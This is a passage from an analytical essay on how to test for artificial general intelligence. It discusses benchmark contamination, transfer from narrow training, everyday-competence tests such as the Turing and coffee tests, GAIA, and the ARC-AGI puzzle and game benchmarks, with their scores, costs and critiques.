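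At least one set of test questions should stay private, as some of the ARC-AGI puzzles do. Privacy depends on who holds the questions. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that the arrangement stayed secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a strong score on them. Only a verbal agreement barred the company from training on the problems, and outsiders had no way to check whether it had complied. Testing a commercial model also means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so Zhang and colleagues kept a small reserve that they never sent to anyone.

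Finally, the tester replaces questions after use. Zhang and colleagues committed in advance to publishing GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. With such a commitment, others can eventually inspect the questions and know when to stop trusting new scores. Each new edition of a test needs its own difficulty check, or lower scores on a harder edition will look like a decline in the models.

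### A worked example

Suppose one version of a model scores 70 on a public benchmark and the next version scores 90. On a fresh set of matched questions, the same two versions score 70 and 78. So 12 of the 20 points gained on the public benchmark did not carry over to new questions of the same kind.

Confidence in this result depends on the size of the sets. If each has 500 questions, the standard errors of the four scores are about 2.0, 1.3, 2.0 and 1.9 points. The standard error of the 12-point difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 3.7, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 19 points. With 100 questions in each set, the interval would be about −4 to 28 points, and the tester could not rule out that the whole gain carried over. These intervals treat the four runs as independent, but both versions answer the same questions, so a paired analysis would usually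 give a narrower range.

Several things could undermine the inference even with large sets. The fresh questions might be harder only near the top of the scale, where the older version gave no information. The fresh set might also contain errors. If a fifth of its stored answers were wrong, a score of 78 would be almost the maximum, and the apparent shortfall would come from those errors. The two sets might have been run with different time limits or tools. The fresh set might also have leaked, which would make the true gap larger than 12.

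The older version may also have seen some of the public questions. If so, its score of 70 on that set was too high, and its equal score on the fresh set means the fresh questions were easier. The 12 points would then measure only the additional inflation in the newer version's score.

Even a sound result does not establish the cause. Memorised answers could produce the 12 points, and so could choosing the newer version from 30 candidates by their public scores. The 8 points show improvement on this kind of question, which may have come from training on many similar questions. The tester would need to find a gain on tasks that differ in form and subject before calling the 8 points broader ability.

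### Whether training on many narrow tasks produces breadth

Developers can plausibly argue that a model trained on enough narrow tasks may pick up methods common to those tasks, such as breaking a problem into steps or checking an answer, and then apply them elsewhere. Language models acquired a wide range of skills from one narrow task, predicting the next word of a text. On this view, working towards hundreds of benchmarks is a reasonable way to build general ability.

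How much transfer matters depends on the definition of AGI. A system trained separately for most economically valuable work would qualify under OpenAI's Charter even if no skill carried over from one job to another, but it would not qualify under a definition that requires learning new skills.

The GSM1k study offers some evidence that skills transfer to new problems. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap between its scores on GSM8k and on the new GSM1k problems. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had protected only its largest model from contamination, so they inferred that a strong enough model learns to reason even if it has seen the test.

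Training experiments show how easily transfer fails. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 school problems with one added clause. It improved slightly on new problems of that kind but got worse on problems with two added clauses. In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino et al. (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to solve mathematics problems by writing programs. With the standard method, its accuracy on the two-clause problems fell from 58.8% to 20.1% in one set-up. In another set-up, accuracy rose from 29.8% to 67.3% with a reward that took account of answer length and no penalty for drifting from the original model. The type of task was the same throughout, so transfer depended heavily on the details of training.

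Roig, whose company sells AI software to businesses, found that newer Llama and Qwen models did not always handle files and databases better than their predecessors, even though they scored higher on traditional benchmarks. This finding bears more directly on general ability, but the study covers mainly open-weight models from 2025 and only a few kinds of office task.

Most of these studies used small or older models, and the mathematical ones tested transfer only to other mathematics. A more direct experiment would train separate copies of one strong model on 5, 20 and 80 kinds of task, with the same total amount of training, and test them all on kinds that none had practised. Scores on the unpractised tasks would rise with the number of kinds if training on specific tasks broadened the model's ability, but would stay flat while practised scores climbed if the models learned little that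 transferred to other tasks.

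## Tests of everyday competence, from the Turing test to making coffee

Many proposed tests of AGI require a machine to do something an ordinary adult can do, such as chat with a stranger or make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The proposers usually reasoned that people need general intelligence for the task, so a machine would too. This reasoning has failed before, because engineers found ways to do particular tasks with much narrower abilities.

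Chess is the best-known case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess machines later beat the best human players but could do little else. The essay gives self-driving cars as another example. In the 1960s, a car that could drive itself through traffic might have looked like proof of AGI, but Google made the problem easier by mapping almost every road in detail beforehand.

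### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each of which tries to pass as the human, and then decides which is which. The interrogator may ask about anything, so Turing thought a successful machine would have to imitate people in almost any field of activity. He predicted that by the end of the century an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

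Some later writers turned Turing's prediction into a pass mark of 30%. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of judges at one event that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its mistakes. Jones and Bergen (2024) argue in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* that 50% is a better standard, because at that rate interrogators do no better than guessing. In their experiment, each interrogator talked to a single partner for five minutes and judged whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time.

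Turing's three-party game is harder for the machine, since the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had up to five minutes. The researchers told some models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them background such as recent news. They told others to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

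| AI system | Told to adopt the persona | Games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | does not apply | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

The interrogator had to choose which of two partners was human. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona in 73% of its games, so the real people playing against it won 27%. The figure of 67% for real people, which some summaries compare with the 73%, comes from the 2024 experiment, where nobody had to choose between two partners.

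A machine can win more than half the games because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human, and interrogators who relied on it were often right. A model therefore does better on this test of intelligence if it hides some of what it knows.

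The persona also came from the researchers. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen respond to objections about the persona by arguing that every AI system needs some instructions and that a developer could train the same manner into a model. Both points are fair, but the 73% is still a result for GPT-4.5 using a strategy that people chose for it.

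Lack of time doesn't explain the result. The typical five-minute game had only eight messages, but Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, and interrogators chose GPT-5 in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The study did not recruit expert interrogators or pay people for correct answers, either of which might have made detection easier.

These experiments are strong evidence that language models can pass as human strangers in a short chat. They leave most of general ability untested, because no model had to finish a piece of work, use a file or remember what someone told it the day before. A failure would also reveal little, since a system that answered every question instantly and correctly would be recognised as a machine. An article by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes a proposal to judge AI by increasingly demanding evidence, with adequate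 conversation on the lowest tier, below olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems.

### Coffee and flat-pack furniture

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in a 2007 interview that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar home. J. Storrs Hall turned the remark into a test for a 2009 workshop on AGI, and Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* sets out his rules. The robot starts at the front door of a typical home whose owner has no connection with the robot's makers. It knocks, explains itself, finds the kitchen and the equipment, makes coffee to the owner's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

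Hall thought the robot would need vision, speech, planning and fine control of its hands, but the hardest part would be using them together when nobody had set up the problem in advance. He argued that its makers could give it a database of every coffee machine but couldn't program the movements for every kitchen, so it would have to learn. He guessed that a ten-year-old could manage most homes after a week of practice. He noted that building a coffeemaker into the robot would be much cheaper than programming all these skills by hand. He meant this as an argument for machines that can learn any household chore, but a robot with a built-in coffeemaker could also pass any version of the test that asks only for a cup of coffee, without the skills the test is meant to measure.

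Shorter versions of the test soon circulated. The one that MIRI quotes, from a 2012 paper by Ben Goertzel and colleagues, omits the doorbell and the conversation and requires only that the robot go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee. In January 2024 Figure AI showed its humanoid Figure 01 operating a Keurig, a machine that brews coffee from capsules, after training on videos of people doing it. In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh described a robotic arm that took spoken instructions and made coffee in a kitchen where objects moved while it worked. The Edinburgh arm had to adapt much more than Figure 01 did. Many people remember the test only as making coffee, which both robots did, but neither had to enter a stranger's house and find the kitchen.

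In the flat-pack furniture test, or Ikea test, an AI system views the parts and instructions for a piece of furniture and controls a robot to assemble it. A person doing this has to match drawings to parts, work out an order and notice when a panel is the wrong way round. In 2013, robots at MIT assembled an Ikea Lack table in ten minutes without human help. They worked out the order of assembly from the shapes of the parts, without needing the instructions. The table met the test's wording, which specifies only "a product", but it is a top with four legs, and a wardrobe with sliding doors would have been harder.

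Even a robot that rarely fails at a single movement could do badly at the full coffee test. A robot that succeeded at each step 96% of the time would complete a 20-step visit to a stranger's kitchen only about 44% of the time if any mistake ended the visit. Its performance would therefore depend heavily on whether it could recover from mistakes.

A lower score can be better evidence of general ability if a single system achieves it on varied tasks. Suppose a language model that also writes software and answers questions were given control of a simulated humanoid, tried ten tasks ten times each, and succeeded in 60 of the 100 attempts. That would suggest more generality than a near-perfect record at assembling one table. But a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real kitchen, and ten tasks are a small sample of possible physical tasks. Treating the attempts as independent gives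 a 95% interval of about 50% to 69% for the success rate on these ten tasks, but the model's rate on other tasks could be well outside that range.

### A degree, a job and a million dollars

Other proposals use long tasks, which are harder to pass with a single trick. In 2012 Goertzel suggested that a robot would be an AGI when it could enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. The test appears to require learning over several years, in many subjects and among other people. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial general intelligence* pointed out that by 2024 language models could pass degree-level exams without attending any classes. Exams are the easiest part of a degree to grade. A student who passes one has usually learned the subject during the course, but a model may have learned it in training and be unable to learn another subject from lectures.

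In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed the employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that AI programs can do acceptably. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) gives examples from a government list of more than 1,500 jobs, including receptionist, roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher and marriage counselor. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his answer to colleagues who might find the test too difficult: "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Nilsson later relaxed one condition, so that a machine only has to be able to do a job and no employer has to replace anyone with it.

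A test that only counts jobs does not require a general system, because 1,500 separate machines could do 1,500 jobs. Nilsson wanted to exclude this, and Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quote him arguing for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of these jobs. They required that an AGI need no reprogramming for a new task. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, would have needed substantial reprogramming before it could work in insurance, which they compared to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

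MIRI suggested giving the machine a vocational exam for each job, but conceded that this was a little unfair because probably no single person could pass them all. Comparing the machine with a different skilled person in each job reduces the unfairness, but then "human level" means the level of a whole workforce. Later benchmarks apply the idea by sampling tasks from occupations rather than testing all 1,500 jobs.

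In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft AI, proposes testing what an AI can achieve in the world by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. He objected that the Turing test does not measure whether a system can plan over long periods, which he considers key to intelligence, according to Fortune (2023). His test would require such planning, and the AI would also have to choose a product, deal with suppliers and respond to poor sales. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reported that in January 2026 he was still describing the test as the next big milestone on the way to AGI.

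Profit is easy to measure, but it depends heavily on luck. An agent that staked everything on a fair bet with a tenfold payout would reach $1 million one time in ten. A company that ran 20 such agents would have an 88% chance of at least one success to announce. Stocking a single fashionable product is a similar gamble, though the odds are harder to calculate. The test would be much more informative if the tester ran many agents, reported every result and gave the same amount of money to experienced traders. Even then, it would measure skill at only one kind of business, and most people would fail it.

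### GAIA, a test of everyday assistance

*GAIA* (General AI Assistants, 2023), by Mialon and colleagues, uses hundreds of small tasks instead of a single impressive feat. Each question has one short, definite answer, but finding it may involve searching the web, reading a PDF, examining a picture or listening to a recording. For example, a question might come with a café's sales spreadsheet and ask how much money came from food alone. According to *AIOS* (2024), there are 466 questions, divided into three levels by the number of steps and tools needed. The scores below, in percent, come from *MMAC-Copilot* (2024).

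| Level | What a question requires | People | GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most about 5 steps and little tool use | 93.9 | 30.3 |
| 2 | about 5 to 10 steps and several tools | 91.8 | 9.7 |
| 3 | long sequences with varied tools | 87.3 | 0 |

A search engine alone found 7.4% of the answers at Level 1 and none above it, so people could not look most of them up directly. The large gap between people and GPT-4 was striking because the same models were already doing well on professional exams. The human scores may overstate how well ordinary users would do, since they come from the annotators who checked the questions and may have been more careful. GPT-4 also had help selecting tools, because a person chose suitable plugins for each question.

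The gap narrowed quickly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the 165 questions of GAIA's public validation set, and Claude Opus 4 did best with 64.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64.2% for about $122, compared with $666 for Opus 4, but it scored only 37.0% with a different scaffold and without the high reasoning setting. All these models are more than a year old, so the leading systems of late 2026 would probably score considerably higher. But a high score on the public set would now be weak evidence, because the questions have been online since 2023 and the systems being tested can search the web.

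Reports of GAIA scores also need to state how many attempts the system had. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) distinguishes the average success rate of a single run from the chance that at least one of several runs is correct. A system with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly would score about 94% if it had three independent attempts at each question and only one had to be right. But someone using the system for an errand usually can't tell which of three answers is right.

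GAIA tests a far wider range of tasks than making coffee does, and its exact answers make it easy to grade. But requiring exact answers also limits it to tasks that end in a fact. By design, the questions exclude actions such as uploading a file or posting a comment, so an assistant can get full marks without changing anything on a user's behalf.

### Unannounced work

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to tests whose tasks developers can see in advance. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that teams end up tuning their models to published test sets, at least indirectly. In his Turing-AGI test, the judge is free to choose the tasks, just as Turing's judge could choose the questions, but the system has to do work rather than pass as human. The judge designs an experience lasting several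 days for a subject who has a computer with a browser and video calls. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls while receiving feedback. A system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

The judge reveals nothing beforehand, so the developer can't prepare the system for a particular job. The training period also tests whether the system can learn from instruction, which degree exams do not. Ng thinks the public would expect a real AGI to pass. He also thinks it would be useful if every system failed, because that would reduce exaggerated expectations.

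The proposal leaves the number of judges and jobs open. A single judge who chooses call-centre work would test only that kind of work, and a company could look for a lenient judge or announce only its one success among several attempts. Several independent judges, each with a different kind of work, would fix much of this. Keeping the work secret also makes results harder to compare, because next year's judges may set easier jobs. To make results comparable, the tester can give every competing system and a group of skilled people the same jobs in the same week, before anyone discusses them.

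### The coffee test, rewritten

The short coffee test announces its one task years ahead, leaves the choice of house to whoever stages the demonstration, and allows a robot that can do nothing else. Changing only one of these leaves the others open. If the tester varies the kitchens but keeps the task, a developer can build an excellent coffee robot. If the tester only adds chores, the developer can rehearse them all in one kitchen. A stricter version could use these rules:

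1. The developer submits one robot with one version of its software and changes neither until the test is over. The robot may learn from what it sees and hears during the visits.
2. The tester draws 60 homes at random from a large list of volunteers who have no connection with the developer, and keeps the addresses secret.
3. People outside the company write 300 household chores. Making coffee is one of them, and others might be packing a suitcase for a wet week or finding out why a drawer sticks. The tester draws a different chore for each home, and the householder reads it out when the robot arrives.
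4. The robot uses only what is in the home. The householder may answer questions but may not touch anything.
5. On another day, an adult who has never been in the home does the same chore with the same instructions and time limit.
6. Someone who did not watch checks both results against a list written with the chore. Serious damage counts as failure.

A built-in coffeemaker is useless in 59 or 60 of these homes. A detailed map of one kitchen or a recording of one successful demonstration doesn't help either. The developer could still bundle hundreds of specialised programs and add a switch that picks the right one. MIRI's essay calls such a bundle a "Kludge AI" rather than a general intelligence, because it could not necessarily solve an unforeseen problem. Withholding the chores from the developer tests this, since the switch has no program to select when a chore falls outside the bundle.

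Suppose the robot completes 54 of the 60 chores and the people complete 57. The robot's success rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%, so the tester couldn't tell whether it was slightly worse than the people or just as good. The test would require 120 visits, but the result would still be far more informative than a test of making one cup of coffee. Developers would train their robots on household chores in general, and the tester has no reason to object, because preparing for any chore in any home is close to having the ability being tested.

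The claim would cover chores in homes like those on the list. A robot that passed might be unable to reconcile a set of accounts, so anyone who wanted to call it an AGI would also have to give it several days of Ng's unannounced office work, again without changing its software. Researchers often use puzzles and games to test how systems handle the unfamiliar, partly because inventing them and keeping them secret costs less than visiting 60 kitchens.

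## Testing how a system handles what it has not seen

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge. Suppose two programs play a card game equally well, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. The first would probably be the better choice for a game that neither has played, because it learned from far less practice.

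Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His measure has these parts:

- The scope is the range of tasks over which the tester compares systems. A claim about human-like general intelligence needs a scope as wide as the range of things people can learn.
- Priors are what the system already knows about a task before it starts, whether from its developers or, in people, from evolution.
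- Experience is the relevant information the system receives while it learns the task.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond that experience. It is zero if the system can pass by repeating what it practised.

Roughly, the formula sets a fixed level of skill for each task, divides the generalization difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, and averages the results over the tasks in scope. A system scores well if it generalizes far from few priors and little experience.

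Chollet expresses these quantities through the lengths of shortest programs, so they can't be calculated exactly, for the same reason that universal intelligence can't. Even rough estimates are difficult to make for a language model, because its training text may include puzzle books, programming exercises and discussions of the test itself, and nobody knows how much of this helps with a given puzzle. If the tester underestimates that help, a method the model learned in training will look like one it devised during the test.

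Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, avoids the calculation by trying to hold these quantities constant. Its puzzles assume only knowledge that nearly everyone has from early childhood, for example, that objects persist and shapes have an inside and an outside. Every solver gets the same few examples, and each puzzle has its own rule.

### Solving a grid puzzle

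Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has a handful of example pairs, each made up of an input grid and an output grid. A grid has up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colours. The solver works out the rule that turns inputs into outputs and applies it to a new input. Here is an invented puzzle of this kind.

1. The first input shows three blue shapes on a black background. In the output, the largest shape, which is also the furthest left, has turned red. The rule could depend on size or on position.
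2. In the second pair, the largest shape is on the right, and it turns red too. That rules out position.
3. The third input has a bar nine cells long and a compact block of twelve cells. The block turns red, so the rule depends on the number of cells and not on length.
4. The test input has seven shapes. The solver must produce the whole output grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

Developers can practise on public puzzles, but official scores come from hidden ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and keeps two hidden sets. The fully private set is for contests in which programs run offline. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models on their companies' servers, which carries a small risk of a leak. That risk affects which models the foundation will test. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation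 at first declined to test the model because Anthropic required submitted questions to be retained.

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The puzzles were much harder for programs. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private set by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best contest score was 53.5%, achieved mainly through test-time training, in which a program adjusts a model during the test using the examples in each puzzle.

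In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set in an efficient setting and 87.5% with much more computation. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* put the cost at about $30 per task in the first setting and $3,000 in the second, so a gain of about 12 points made each task about a hundred times more expensive. A person earning $20 an hour would cost about 17 cents for 30 seconds of work. ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best systems. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to November 2026, ten models share a score of 98.5%.

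### Harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The puzzles still use grids but require longer reasoning. A puzzle may require several rules in sequence, or include symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer from the examples. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and the foundation kept only those that people had solved. The average solving time was about 300 seconds, ten times as long as for the previous version.

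Higher scores in 2025 cost much more per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the contest winner, a team from Nvidia, reached 24% for $0.20 per task. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 and a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro at 54% for $30, so each higher score cost more than ten times as much as the one before. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

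Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% in April 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, a list of published scores from There's AI For That. In the foundation's table, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November.

Offline systems also improved on the previous year, when the best contest entry solved a quarter of the puzzles. On 4 December the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on the fully private set, and that three other teams had passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A high score no longer required a leading company's budget. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard by running a compressed open model on four modest graphics processors for twelve hours.

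### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the still puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block move, push it onto a marked square and find that the level has ended. Later levels combine the rules discovered in earlier ones.

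The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. For each level, the tester divides the human action count by the system's count and squares the result. The human count is the median among first-time players who finished the level. If people need 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25% for the level and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A system can earn a small bonus for beating the human count, but the foundation limits this bonus so that one lucky exploit can't dominate the average.

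Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15. A system that matches people on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth, and fails the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

The foundation stops a run once the system has used five times as many actions on a level as a human. A system that finished every level within this limit would score at least 4%. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it must have failed more than half the levels rather than just finishing them slowly.

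The phrase "humans can solve 100%" means that some untrained people can solve each game. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the foundation accepted it if at least two finished. A typical visitor would not finish every game. The median also leaves out people who gave up, so a score of 100% means matching successful players on every game, which is a higher standard than matching an average person.

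### Results on ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory

Models still scored below 1% in the spring, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July. GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, another word for the scaffold. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

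| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, but Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points without it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July, with GPT-5.6, how much the setup can affect scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result in the Standard harness. People who compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's earlier 7.8% were therefore comparing different conditions as well as different models. Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness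 was still a very large improvement.

The two columns are useful for different comparisons. Human players remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so comparing a model with people is less fair if the model cannot do the same. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same form of memory, which suits a comparison between models.

Memory also affected cost. Astra's run on the 55 semi-private games cost $26,098 with the Standard harness and $18,817 with the adapter, or about $475 and $340 per game. More reasoning made the Standard runs cheaper because Astra finished games in fewer moves. At medium effort, the Standard run cost $48,090 and scored only 38.6%. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $20 per solved game. Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, but even its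 cheaper run cost about 17 times as much as the human testers.

The contest for offline systems is not yet saturated. Tufa Labs won it with a score of 72.56%, and Faisal reports that no one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Objections to the ARC tests

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that there is nothing general about ARC, calling it "so specific and weird." José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València suggested that the grids might only test image recognition, since earlier language models could solve similar problems when the grids were described in text. Early experiments with ARC-AGI-3 count against Hernández-Orallo's suggestion. Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers at Duke University gave it a specially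 built harness, so it could evidently read the screen. But it scored 0% on another game with or without that harness.

However, the foundation's own table supports Recht. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Different harnesses may account for some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3. Even so, a model's score on the grid puzzles was a poor predictor of its score on games by the same designers, and most human work is far less like the puzzles than those games are.

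Another objection is that a system can replace insight with heavy computation. Science News describes this as generating every possible answer, which is impossible for most puzzles. A 10 by 10 grid in ten colours, for example, has 10^100 possible versions. Searching through possible rules is feasible, however, and can be very cheap. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a search program without a neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 per task. A network with only 7 million parameters, described in a paper that won a 2025 award from ARC Prize, reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. These results show that a moderate score does not require a large budget, but they do not show how an expensive system earned a high score.

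ARC-AGI-3 counts every wrong move, which penalises blind trial and error. It does not count reasoning between moves, so a system could try out thousands of moves in a private simulation and then play the best sequence. That may be good planning, and people do it too on a smaller scale. Readers can judge it only if the tester reports the cost as well as the number of moves.

Training on similar puzzles is harder to rule out. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of new grid puzzles, then check the answers with a program and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The hidden puzzles would then be familiar to the model even though they remained secret. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that this may have happened, by accident or on purpose. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model's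 reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

Something similar may have happened with the games. The Decoder compared Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on this genre. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the results do not exclude broader gains in reasoning. Both can be right, since practice on many games may teach a method of exploring that works well unless the rules are too unusual.

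A high score also does not necessarily predict useful work. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared ARC scores with Chatbot Arena votes and with results on tasks such as extracting names from text, and found limited correlation. This evidence is weak for current systems because it covers a small number of older models and the Arena has its own faults. The foundation replies that ARC-AGI-1 was the first benchmark to detect reasoning models, which later made coding agents commercially useful, but this is one successful forecast, recognised afterwards. The two findings are compatible because a test can detect a new kind of ability without ranking products by usefulness.

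### Building a test with unfamiliar rules

When building such a test, it is best to design the rules before the artwork, because a familiar game with new pictures is still familiar. ARC-AGI-3's designers checked novelty by writing programs that solved each game. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. The designers also excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Except in the opening levels, they required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

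The hidden tasks should differ from the public ones in their mechanics. The foundation made its 25 public games easier than the 110 hidden ones, with few mechanics in common. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reached 99% on the same games with Claude models and their own harness, rerunning games with low scores and keeping the better result (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Such scores are weak evidence of how a system would do on the hidden games. A contestant quoted by ARC Prize found that his own checks on public games did not reliably predict his place on the leaderboard.

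Untrained people should then try every task once, without instructions. The foundation's sessions lasted 90 minutes, with a soft limit of 20 minutes per game. It recorded attempts on 414 candidate games, and its final sets contain 135, so a tester should expect to discard or rework most of what the writers produce. The report should state what share of people solved each task, not only whether anyone did. If two people in ten finish a game, a system that fails it has done no worse than most people.

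Testers should set limits on attempts, actions and money before the first run. It helps to publish two scores, one with spending capped at roughly the cost of paying a person to take the test, such as $20 per game, and one with no spending limit. A system that scores 30% with the cap and 95% without it can solve the tasks but would be too expensive to be a good replacement for people. A score of 95% under both conditions would be much better evidence that the system is efficient.

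### Measuring improvement during the test

A final score doesn't show whether a system learned the rules during the test or already knew something very like them. In a game with levels, a tester can separate the two by letting one copy of the system play from the first level, starting a second copy with no memory of the game at level 4, and comparing how they do on that level.

Suppose the experienced copy finishes level 4 in 30 actions and the fresh copy needs 90. The first three levels saved the system 60 actions. Another system might need 30 actions with or without that experience, so the earlier levels gave it no measurable benefit. It may have met similar games in training, or the level may be easy to work out from scratch. If people given the same comparison benefit a great deal from the first three levels, then level 4 is not easy, and training on similar games is the more likely explanation.

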